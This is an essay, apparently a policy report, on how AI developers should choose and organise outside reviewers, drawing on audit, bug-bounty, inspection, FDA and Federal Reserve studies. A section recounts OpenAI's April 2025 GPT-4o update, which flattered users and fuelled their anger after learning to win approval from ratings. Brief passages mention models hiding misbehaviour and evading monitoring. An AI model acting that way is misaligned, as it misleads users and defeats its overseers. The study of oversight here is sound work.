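The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors comes from a study of factories in India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have regular environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution readings could expect to lose the client.

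The economists worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years and included 473 plants. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
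- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where honestly reported readings would not be expected to cluster. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as meeting a limit it exceeded.

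The reform also changed what the plants did, as well as what the regulator knew about them. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This strongly suggests that the false reports came from the old incentives rather than from a shortage of honest or competent auditors in Gujarat. The experiment is therefore very good evidence about conflicts of interest, but it offers almost none about the effects of a shared outlook, because auditors with the right equipment would get similar readings from the same chimney whatever their assumptions. The economists also introduced the reforms as a package, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown.

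### Assigning reviewers from a small pool

Gujarat had many plants and enough auditors to share among them, but AI has a few developers and a few dozen evaluating organisations, only some of which could handle an embedded review. Suppose four organisations qualify, two developers need two each, and no organisation may work for both. Once a lottery has assigned two organisations to one developer, the other developer gets the remaining two. This restriction is realistic, because Reuters reported that developers and evaluators were discussing a ban on working inside two companies at once, to stop secrets from passing between the companies.

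Even so, a lottery would prevent industrial selection. In the example of the five teams, drawing two by lot gives an average flagging rate of 30% over many draws, the same as the whole pool, whereas the developer's repeated choices brought it down to 15%. A single draw can still go badly, because one of the ten possible pairs consists of the two most lenient teams, but the chance of drawing that pair three times running is one in a thousand. A team would also lose nothing by being strict, because its findings would not affect its chance in the next draw.

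A lottery cannot correct a blind spot that everyone in the pool shares, so the eligibility rules would matter more for diversity than the draw. An assigning body could divide the pool by background and draw one team from each group, such as AI safety research and accident investigation. This would guarantee some variety in every panel, although a team new to AI would need time and help to do the work.

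Central payment is easier to adopt because it works with any number of reviewers. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common fund that would end assessors' direct financial dependence on the companies they assess. Anthropic agrees in principle. According to Stanciuc, when Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, it also said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. A fund would do little to change METR's position, because METR already refuses fees and depends on the developers for access. The equivalent reform for METR would be a fixed term of access that a developer could end only for a stated reason, such as a security breach.

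Back-checks would carry over to only part of the reviewers' work. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests, or the assigning body could hide known flaws in a copy of a monitoring system and count how many the reviewers report. Either would expose carelessness or leniency in finding flaws. But there is no known correct answer to compare an overall judgement of risk with, at least until something goes wrong. Because later checks on those judgements are so weak, it matters more who appoints the reviewers.

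An outside body that appoints reviewers also has its own interests. A government may want a national company to succeed or favour reviewers who share its politics. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has asked the European Commission to strengthen its draft rules on the independence and competence of the experts it appoints. In the United States, the opinion piece in Fortune supports a bill, the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would create a market for independent verification. A market alone would not be enough, since Gujarat already had one in which the plants chose and paid the auditors.

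The reform in Gujarat also relied on a law that required plants to be audited, even if they disliked the auditor assigned to them. AI developers take part in embedded review voluntarily, so a developer that disliked the result of a lottery could refuse to join the scheme or withdraw from it. Until a law requires review, an independent body can probably assign only reviewers whom developers will accept.

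## How much do additional reviewers find?

How many reviewers to appoint for a restricted AI system depends on how much the next one is likely to add. Little of the evidence on this concerns AI. Researchers in other fields have studied people who hunt for bugs for money, teams that separately check the same document, and analysts who answer the same question using the same data.

### Bug hunters slow down, and newcomers start fresh

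Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in the companies' software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne's website in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, using the date and amount of each reward.

Programmes with more researchers had more rewarded bugs. The number of rewarded bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many. This is weak evidence of what one more researcher would add to a given programme, because it compares different programmes. A large company has more code, and so more bugs, and its fame attracts more researchers. On any one piece of software, each extra person should find fewer new bugs than the person before.

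The results for individuals are more useful. Within one programme, the chance that a researcher finds a kth bug falls roughly as k to the power −1.85, which makes a tenth bug about 70 times rarer than a first. Across all the programmes a researcher takes part in, the exponent is −1.05, and a tenth bug is only about 11 times rarer. People who have almost stopped finding bugs in one company's software go on finding them in another's. Maillart and colleagues see this as support for an older theory, in which each person finds the bugs that suit their skills and mindset and then struggles to find more.

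Money is another possible explanation. Rewards rise for later bugs, but not fast enough to make up for the falling chance of finding one, and bugs are easier to find in new programmes. Each time a new programme launched, existing ones received one or two fewer reports that month. The data don't include the hours researchers spent searching, so we can't tell from them how many ran out of ideas and how many moved on. A salaried embedded evaluator has less reason to move on but could still run out of ideas.

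Maillart and colleagues advise companies to spend more on recruiting newcomers to a programme than on keeping people who have done well in it. They criticise Uber for using its programme to pick out people to hire, since this might put off researchers who don't expect a job offer. They also think invitation-only programmes face a harder task, because choosing participants is expensive and shrinks the pool.

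AI developers have so far tended to go back to reviewers they know, such as METR. This helps because a team that knows a company's systems can start work at once. But if AI reviewers follow the same pattern as the bug hunters, METR will find much less in its tenth review of a system than in its first, and a competent team that has never seen the system may find more than METR would in that tenth review.

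### Separate teams checking the same thing

Bounty programmes have no record of the bugs that everyone missed, but experimenters can count missed faults if they plant the faults themselves. Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold inspection*, proposed having several teams separately inspect the same requirements document, which sets out what a program must do. After a pilot study, they judged the method cost-effective and possibly suitable for software on which lives or missions depend. In a follow-up, *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992), nine teams inspected a requirements document containing a known number of planted faults.

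With this method, one team of three inspectors detected 35% of the faults, and nine separate teams together detected up to 78%. If every fault were equally hard to find and the teams' misses were independent, the nine teams together would have missed about 2% of the faults (0.65^9). Even at 78%, they missed 22%, about as many as three and a half independent teams would miss (0.65^3.5). The most likely reason is that some faults were hard for every team to find, so the teams tended to miss the same ones.

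Researchers who test how easy software is to use have found a similar pattern, which they call the evaluator effect. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators separately analyse videotapes of the same four test sessions. Together they listed 93 problems. All four evaluators found only 20% of these, and 46% were each found by a single evaluator.

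Without one of the four evaluators, picked at random, the combined list would have lost, on average, a quarter of the problems that only one person detected, or about 11 of the 93 problems listed. A single evaluator working alone would have listed roughly half of the 93.

The evaluators agreed more often on severe problems. All four found 41% of them, and just 22% were found by only one evaluator. With one fewer evaluator, the panel would therefore have missed about 5% or 6% of the severe problems, compared with nearly 12% of all problems. This supports using small panels if serious flaws in AI systems are also easier to see, but they may not be. A model that hides its misbehaviour is dangerous precisely because reviewers have trouble noticing it.

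The effect appears among experienced evaluators as well as beginners. Agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65% depending on the study and method, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, which cites later work by Hertzum and Jacobsen. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a problem. One evaluator may list a confusing menu that the others saw and thought harmless, so a problem on only one list isn't necessarily one the others missed. The experiments with planted faults avoid this difficulty, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

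### Same data, different answers

Judging risk is more like analysing data than finding faults, and analysts can disagree widely even when they have the same evidence. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same data about football matches and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin.

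The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median answer was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for a dark-skinned player, but individual answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, the project's published report, records that the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' prior beliefs did not explain the spread in answers.

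Anyone who had hired a single team would have received one of these answers with no hint of the others. Suppose instead that someone had picked a small panel of teams at random from the 29. The chance that its members would have disagreed about whether the effect was significant rises quickly with the size of the panel:

| Teams on the panel | All find a significant effect | None does | They disagree |
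|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% | – |
| 2 | 47% | 9% | 44% |
| 3 | 31% | 2% | 67% |
| 6 | 8% | Almost 0% | 92% |

Six teams would nearly always have been enough to show that the answer depended on the method of analysis, which was the most important finding from all 29 teams. They would have been less likely to find the extremes, with only about a one-in-five chance of including the team that got 2.93. The table's figures are for teams drawn at random, and six teams with the same training would probably have disagreed less.

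Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed much of the spread to the teams interpreting the question differently. They argue that results differ far less when the question is precise. If they are right, some of what looks like useful diversity among reviewers is only confusion about the task. An AI company that asks three teams whether its monitoring is "adequate" may get different answers because each team interprets the word differently. It would learn more by asking them all what share of a specified kind of sabotage the monitoring would catch.

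### Whether access changes the questions people ask

All these studies gave reviewers material that someone else had chosen, then measured only how much they found in it or how they interpreted it. Restricting access can also prevent people from asking questions that the insiders have not thought of. Two studies of scientific research measured what happened when access became easier.

The first concerns laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use the mice had to buy costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, ended these requirements through agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999. According to the American Economic Association, researchers then only had to fill in a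 one-page form and pay a small fee.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to 2,171 papers, each of which had introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered 130 of these mice, and the others provided a comparison. Citations to the papers on the 130 mice rose by 30% relative to the rest, and by 43% in the longer run. Most of the increase came from people and subjects that had no previous connection with the mouse in question:

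| What Murray and colleagues counted | Change among those new to the mouse | Change among those already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13%, not statistically significant |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords describing the research | +26% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

The keywords are the best evidence that the questions changed. An indexing service assigned them, so scientists could not have produced the result by describing old work in fashionable new terms. Murray and colleagues (2016) draw the same conclusion in the published version. They also report that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements, which might have happened if patents had been their reason for creating them.

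The two kinds of mice had been under different restrictions, which seems to have affected the kind of research that grew when those restrictions were eased. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. Once they became available, citations in basic-research journals rose by 120%, while citations in applied journals did not change. Scientists could already get Onco mice, but DuPont had a claim on what they later developed. After the agreement, applied citations rose by 57% and basic ones did not change significantly. The Cre-lox figure is based on only 28 mice, so its size is uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that an AI developer should consider restrictions on access separately from restrictions on the use of results, because each can discourage a different kind of work.

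The study shows that when the paperwork and cost went away, people came with questions that the existing users had not been asking. It does not show that outsiders entered the field, because "new" here includes a famous geneticist who had never cited that particular mouse.

The second study's researchers were closer to the position of AI reviewers, because they were still vetted. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on firms and households. To analyse them, researchers had to submit a proposal, pass a security check, swear an oath of confidentiality and work in a secure room. The Bureau also reviewed their results before they could take them away. For years the only secure room was at the Bureau's headquarters near Washington, but 31 centres opened around the country between 1994 and 2019.

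*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compared economists whose own institution gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere. Use of the confidential data rose by 116% to 118%, but from only one paper per researcher every 200 years. Publications in leading journals rose by about 18%. Economists near a centre were also 9.3% more likely to work on topics associated with the data. They seemed to take up more topics that were new to them, but this increase just missed statistical significance.

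Most of the benefit did not depend on using the secure rooms. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the confidential data, the gains in productivity shrank by only about a quarter. Economists who never used the data learned from colleagues who did and applied their methods to other records. A vetted pool of AI reviewers might help outsiders in the same way, but only if its members can explain publicly how they worked and what they found. Transluce can't do this for an internal-only OpenAI model that it isn't allowed to publish anything about.

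### Who gained from the secure rooms

The centres helped some economists much more than others. Use of the data fell by more than half for people 50 miles from a centre, and distance mattered most to those with the fewest resources. Well-funded economists could hire an assistant, get them cleared and send them to the centre. Researchers from institutions outside the group that ran a centre usually also paid $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

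In *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) identified 589 papers that used the data. Of these, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 38% of other papers, and 42% had an author from a top-ten department, compared with 35%. One administrator told them that an hour's commute was enough to stop a researcher from applying.

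Successful economists may be keener on difficult data, so these percentages do not prove that the system kept anyone out. But they fit the evidence on distance and money. No one designed the system to favour famous departments. The Bureau and its partners deliberately spread the centres across the country, and less prestigious universities got them at about the same pace as the others. The advantage of famous departments came from ordinary obstacles such as forms, fees and travel, which people with money and assistants can get past.

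Nagaraj and colleagues also warn that good data can draw researchers towards questions they can answer with it and away from collecting their own data. Similarly, if a developer offers excellent records of what its models did during training, AI reviewers may all study training and neglect, say, how the models affect their users.

The two studies measured different things, so the contrast between them deserves little weight. Still, the agreements on mice removed most of the procedure, and newcomers supplied most of the growth. The census centres kept the procedure but brought it closer to more people, and established researchers still dominated. If the same pattern holds for AI reviewers, adding seats under the present vetting rules would increase diversity less than making those rules easier to satisfy for some kinds of access. A short registration form for querying a model resembles the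 form for the mice. An application for a place inside METR's team at Anthropic resembles the census procedure, because both protect secrets that a careless visitor could reveal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one episode at OpenAI, a fault got past several groups of testers even though some of them sensed that something was wrong. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

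OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks the company had run on the update. The automated tests generally looked good. A small share of users had tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people, and they seemed to like it. In-house experts had also spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it.

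OpenAI then had to choose between the vague unease of a few experts and good figures from many users. It went with the figures and later called this the wrong decision.

Adding more people to the A/B test would not have helped. Users are likely to rate a model well when it has just praised them, so their errors all ran in the same direction. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test measured those same ratings, among other things. The model had learned to earn approval, and to some extent the test was checking for that.

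*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how ordinary users quickly complained after the release that the model was obsequious. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring had convinced the company to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

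The size of this crowd surely helped, but the form of its feedback probably mattered as much. Users in the A/B test could express a preference, while users who complained could say what was wrong, which helped others recognise the same fault in their own conversations. One clear description of the fault was more useful than thousands of ratings. This suggests that a small panel could have caught the problem if someone on it had been looking for flattery, or if the company had made its experts explain what seemed wrong before it went ahead.

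OpenAI promised something similar. It said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative, and it added tests for sycophancy. In some cases, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try a model and comment directly before launch. Volunteers are a compromise between experts and the public, although people who enjoy trying unfinished models may have different tastes from most users.

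This is a single case, and it is biased because the public hears about the faults that testers missed but rarely about those they caught. The fault was also visible in everyday conversation, and the company could reverse it in a few days. It would be reckless to wait for users to discover that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Which losses a small pool can avoid

A small pool of teams can avoid much of the loss that comes from relying on one interpretation of the evidence. Two or three teams would often reveal a disagreement like the one about referees, and six would almost always do so. Each team can also try more than one method. For researchers who cannot recruit dozens of teams, the referee project's leaders recommend running every defensible analysis of the data and reporting how the answers vary, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers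 Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. A team assessing an AI company's monitoring could likewise vary its assumptions about how well the model can evade detection and report how its conclusions change, though it would still leave out any assumption that none of its members thought of.

Organisers can also keep reviewers from duplicating work. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* proposes giving each inspector a different class of faults to look for and a systematic technique for finding them, instead of having everyone search for everything. On an AI panel, one reviewer might look only for ways to switch off the monitoring and another only for gaps in its records. But each part then gets only one reviewer's opinion, so this approach suits finding flaws better than judging risk.

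A small pool of reviewers can estimate how many flaws it has missed. Suppose two teams work separately, and one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 5 in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 15 are a quarter of the total, which would be about 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate is probably too low, because teams tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, as the nine inspection teams did. It would still give a developer reason not to treat a list of 30 as complete.

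A small pool of reviewers cannot replace the people nobody knew to invite. The geneticists who took up the DuPont mice brought questions that existing users had not asked, and that no panel of those users could have listed in advance. A developer can reduce this loss by opening as much of the system as it safely can to a much larger group, and by changing some of its reviewers before they run out of ideas. The loss is permanent for the parts that only a few people may ever see, such as internal monitoring or a model that never leaves the company, and nobody can measure it from inside the pool.

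## Do closed expert groups suppress dissent?

A panel may also miss something that one of its own members has noticed, because that member keeps quiet. People who distrust closed review often expect this and call it groupthink, a term that the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). The evidence for his theory is weaker than its fame suggests, but researchers have established several narrower ways in which groups fail to use what their members know.

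### Janis's theory

Janis studied American foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, in which able advisers approved a plan with glaring faults. He thought the main cause was cohesion, because members who valued their place in the group did not want to spoil its agreement. In his account, cohesion became dangerous when the group was also cut off from outside experts, its leader announced a preference early, it had no settled method for comparing options, and its members had similar backgrounds. The other conditions were pressure from a threat and little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

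Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group can't fail and that it is morally right. They explain away warnings and underrate their opponents. They censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects, and some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. Janis also predicted specific flaws in how such a group would make decisions. It would not think through its aims, would consider few options, and would not examine the risks of the one it preferred or reconsider those it had rejected. It would gather little information, favour the reassuring parts and make no plan for failure.

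A closed panel of AI reviewers meets some of these conditions. Its members often have similar training, may face a release deadline, and can't consult most outside colleagues because of confidentiality. How worrying this is depends on whether Janis was right about the causes.

### How the theory has fared

Janis chose most of his cases because they had ended badly, and compared them with only two main successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. If self-censorship is common in government committees generally, it will appear in the records of most fiascos whether or not it caused them. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records Janis had not had, and argued that the presidents' political calculations explained them better than groupthink did.

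Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) rated historical accounts of ten decisions on a standard set of descriptions. Faults in leadership and procedure were associated with the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and outside threats were not. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some team leaders to push their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, while cohesion made no difference to either.

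Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found in 1992 that groups made worse decisions when they were both cohesive and under threat. Threatened groups did better if the experimenters told them that background music might distract them. The music gave them an excuse for failing, so their improvement suggests that the members had been protecting the group's image.

Reviewers of this research disagree about how much of the theory to keep. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), found little support for the full model and wanted to replace it with a general account of group problem-solving that does not assume a bad result. James Esser, in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), judged the theory more favourably, though mainly because it had prompted useful research. Turner and Pratkanis, also in 1998, wanted to rebuild it around a group's defence of its image.

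The evidence therefore gives an AI oversight panel more reason to worry about a chair who announces a conclusion early than about friendship among the reviewers. Few studies have separately tested the effect of isolation from outsiders, which closed review always involves.

### Better-tested ways that groups lose information

Groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows. In an experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member knew only some of that candidate's good points, although the four together knew them all, fewer than a quarter of groups did. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by pooling what they know.

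Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). In a hidden profile, the facts needed to find the right answer are split among the group's members. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Restricted access can easily create hidden profiles. If one reviewer has seen the monitoring logs, another has interviewed staff and a third has tested the model, each may hold a fact that seems minor until somebody combines all three.

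People who speak early can also sway those who speak later, even if everyone is behaving sensibly. Suppose an urn holds either two red balls and one blue or two blue and one red, with equal probability. People take turns to draw a ball in secret, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. If the first two say red, a third person who draws blue should still say red, because two red draws and one blue make the mostly red urn twice as likely as the other. Everyone after that is in the same position, so ten announcements may reflect only two people's draws. One time in nine, the first two will both draw the misleading colour and everyone after them will also give the wrong answer. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran this experiment with students in 1997, and chains of people following earlier announcements formed in most of the rounds where they could have.

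Discussion can make like-minded groups more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled small groups of people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were generally more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group were also more alike, even when members gave them anonymously. Similarly, reviewers who all begin slightly reassured about a model could end up very reassured without seeing any new evidence.

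### Herding in votes on new drugs

These experiments mostly used students or members of the public, who had little at stake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers good evidence about experts making real decisions, because it asks committees of outside specialists about difficult drugs and devices. Until August 2007, committee members voted aloud, one after another. Since then, they have voted simultaneously, usually with electronic buttons, and explained their votes afterwards. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

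In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) used this change to estimate how often members followed one another, based on 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs. Votes were unanimous on 48% of the questions under the old procedure and 29% under the new one. This difference alone doesn't prove that members had been following one another, because the questions may have changed and experts often agree because the evidence is clear.

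They therefore built a model in which every member forms a private judgement. Some members vote on that judgement alone, while others also weigh the votes cast so far and switch if those votes point strongly enough the other way. The simultaneous votes help to show how much members agree when nobody can see anyone else's vote. The exact order of yes and no votes under the old procedure then shows how much members followed one another.

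By this estimate, about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier votes. Herd votes were much less common because earlier votes usually agreed with what the member already thought. With about 13 votes per question, roughly one vote per question was changed.

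One member voting with the others despite disagreeing seldom changes the result, but it can hide the disagreement. When Newham and Midjord simulated evenly balanced questions, members were unanimous 9% of the time when they voted simultaneously and 25% of the time when they voted in turn. An outsider who took unanimity as a sign of strong evidence would often have been wrong. Newham and Midjord note that members sometimes herded towards the right answer, but herding towards the wrong one, though rare, did enough damage that simultaneous voting was more accurate on average.

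Temporary members were more likely than regular members to be influenced by earlier votes (55% compared with 38%). An AI panel that brings in an outside specialist for one review could lose much of the benefit if the specialist speaks after the regular members.

The new procedure also seems to have changed the discussion before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA committee meetings, used software to measure how widely the words spoken in each meeting varied in meaning. After 2007, discussions became broader, members shared speaking time more equally, and they directed more of their questions to one another. The broader discussion statistically accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimous votes, after adjustment for differences between meetings. The discussion probably changed because members could no longer wait to hear their colleagues'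 opinions during the vote and had to ask beforehand.

Recommendations may have improved as well:

| Drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Approved without the FDA's most serious warning, but given one later | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |

Problems with the more recent drugs had had less time to emerge. An analysis that allowed for this still found significantly fewer new warnings, but no significant difference in withdrawals. Every committee switched at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in those years.

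Two of the study's findings don't fit the usual picture of groupthink. Committees whose members had attended more meetings together covered a wider range of information, perhaps because people speak more freely among colleagues they know. Committees with larger declared conflicts of interest also covered a wider range, probably because the FDA makes exceptions for people with rare expertise. The second finding supports letting such experts join a discussion but not the final judgement.

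Experts should still talk before they vote. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), another analysis of FDA committees, found that deliberation made their decisions significantly more accurate. Members of AI review teams could make separate estimates, confer, and then submit their final estimates simultaneously.

### What publication did at the Federal Reserve

The FDA's committees meet in public, so secrecy did not cause their herding. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is a better test of secrecy's effects. Its seven governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional reserve banks all join the discussion, though only twelve of the nineteen vote at any time.

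Votes on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) hide much of what its members think. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found that 22% of the recommendations members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) links this public unity to the exceptional power of the committee's chair. Members also seem to have observed an unspoken limit on dissent under Alan Greenspan, who was chair from 1987 to 2006. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* reports that whether members dissented depended partly on the alphabetical order of voting and on how many others had already dissented. This wasted useful information, because dissents helped to predict later changes in interest rates.

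In October 1993, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US monetary policy, learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings since the 1970s. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Members had not chosen or expected the change, so economists could compare how they spoke before and after it.

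In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that in Federal Reserve meetings from 1989 to 1997, members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan once they knew the public would read their words, so secrecy seems to have protected dissent in this case.

Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt that publishing transcripts suppressed dissent. They note that few members disagreed with Greenspan even before 1993, that the drop in dissent was small and that some of the new members were moderates. They also counted sentences containing words typical of reasoned argument in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% after it, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chair. After controlling for the chair and other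 circumstances, they found that publication had no significant effect on the share. This does not refute the finding about dissent, because members can give plenty of reasons while agreeing with their chair.

Publication might also make members prepare better. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) looked for both effects among the 19 members in office when the news broke. When they debated interest rates afterwards, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but used 30% more words and 45% more numbers. The debate became more like a series of prepared speeches. Some of the drop in statements and questions may not be real, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions.

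To get round this problem, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with members who had 20 more years of experience in the Federal Reserve. During the debate on rates, newer members cut back their questions much more than the veterans did, and their language suggested less disagreement. But in the earlier discussion of the economy, they cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics, and their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up more of those topics. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as great as the harm from conformity. Their evidence on dissent is fragile, because the difference between newer and veteran members was not significant when they used Meade and Stasavage's own record of who had disagreed.

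Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that after publication, governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29%, and presidents' rate fell by about 4 points. They also estimate that members' recommendations became more accurate overall, because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their usual preference for high or low rates. If so, some of the lost disagreement had come from bias. The estimate of accuracy depends on a model of when higher or lower rates were right, and publication made recommendations worse in booms. Still, it is a good reason not to judge a panel only by how often its members disagree.

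Transcripts also leave out what people say outside meetings. Hansen and colleagues mention that Greenspan used to visit the other governors before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. An AI oversight panel that had to publish its discussions might settle more of its disagreements in private conversations like these.

### Smallness, secrecy, likeness and dependence

"Closed" can mean that a panel is small, that it works in secret, that its members think alike, or that they need the developer's goodwill to keep their access. A panel may have all four problems, but each has a different remedy.

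None of the field studies isolates the effect of small group size. Newham and Midjord found no significant link between the size of an FDA committee and how often members voted like the person before them, but those committees were generally larger than an AI review team. Older laboratory work suggests that a small panel might leave dissenters without allies. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer.

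If one in five qualified reviewers would object to a developer's conclusion, a random panel of six has a 39% chance of including exactly one of them and a 34% chance of including two or more. With twelve reviewers, the chance of two or more rises to 73%. Adding reviewers would therefore help, but requiring every reviewer to submit a written opinion would help a lone dissenter with less risk to security.

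The Federal Reserve studies come closest to isolating the effect of secrecy, and they suggest that it can make people more candid. But they tested only the delayed publication of what named individuals had said, not whether keeping evidence from outside experts harms a decision, which was Janis's concern about isolated groups. Developers could therefore release as much evidence as they safely can, while the panel publishes its conclusions and disagreements but keeps its working discussions private. If each organisation's conclusion is published under its name, a new organisation may be reluctant to be the only one to disagree. Submitting estimates simultaneously would also help here, since no organisation would know in advance whether others shared its view.

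The Colorado experiment is the most direct evidence on similarity among members, because its organisers deliberately grouped people with similar politics. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that FDA committees with a wider mix of professions had broader discussions, although this is only a correlation. Better voting procedures cannot give a group knowledge that none of its members have.

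No study here isolates the effect of depending on continued access, which may matter most for AI reviewers. Presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks serve renewable five-year terms, and the Fed's governors must approve their appointment. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, once said that young, career-minded presidents with families to feed tended to oppose the governors more gently. Still, presidents disagree with the committee's decisions more often than governors do. In Meade's (2005) figures for 1989 to 1997, members without a vote, all of whom were presidents, voiced disagreement over the interest rate 19.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% for voting members.

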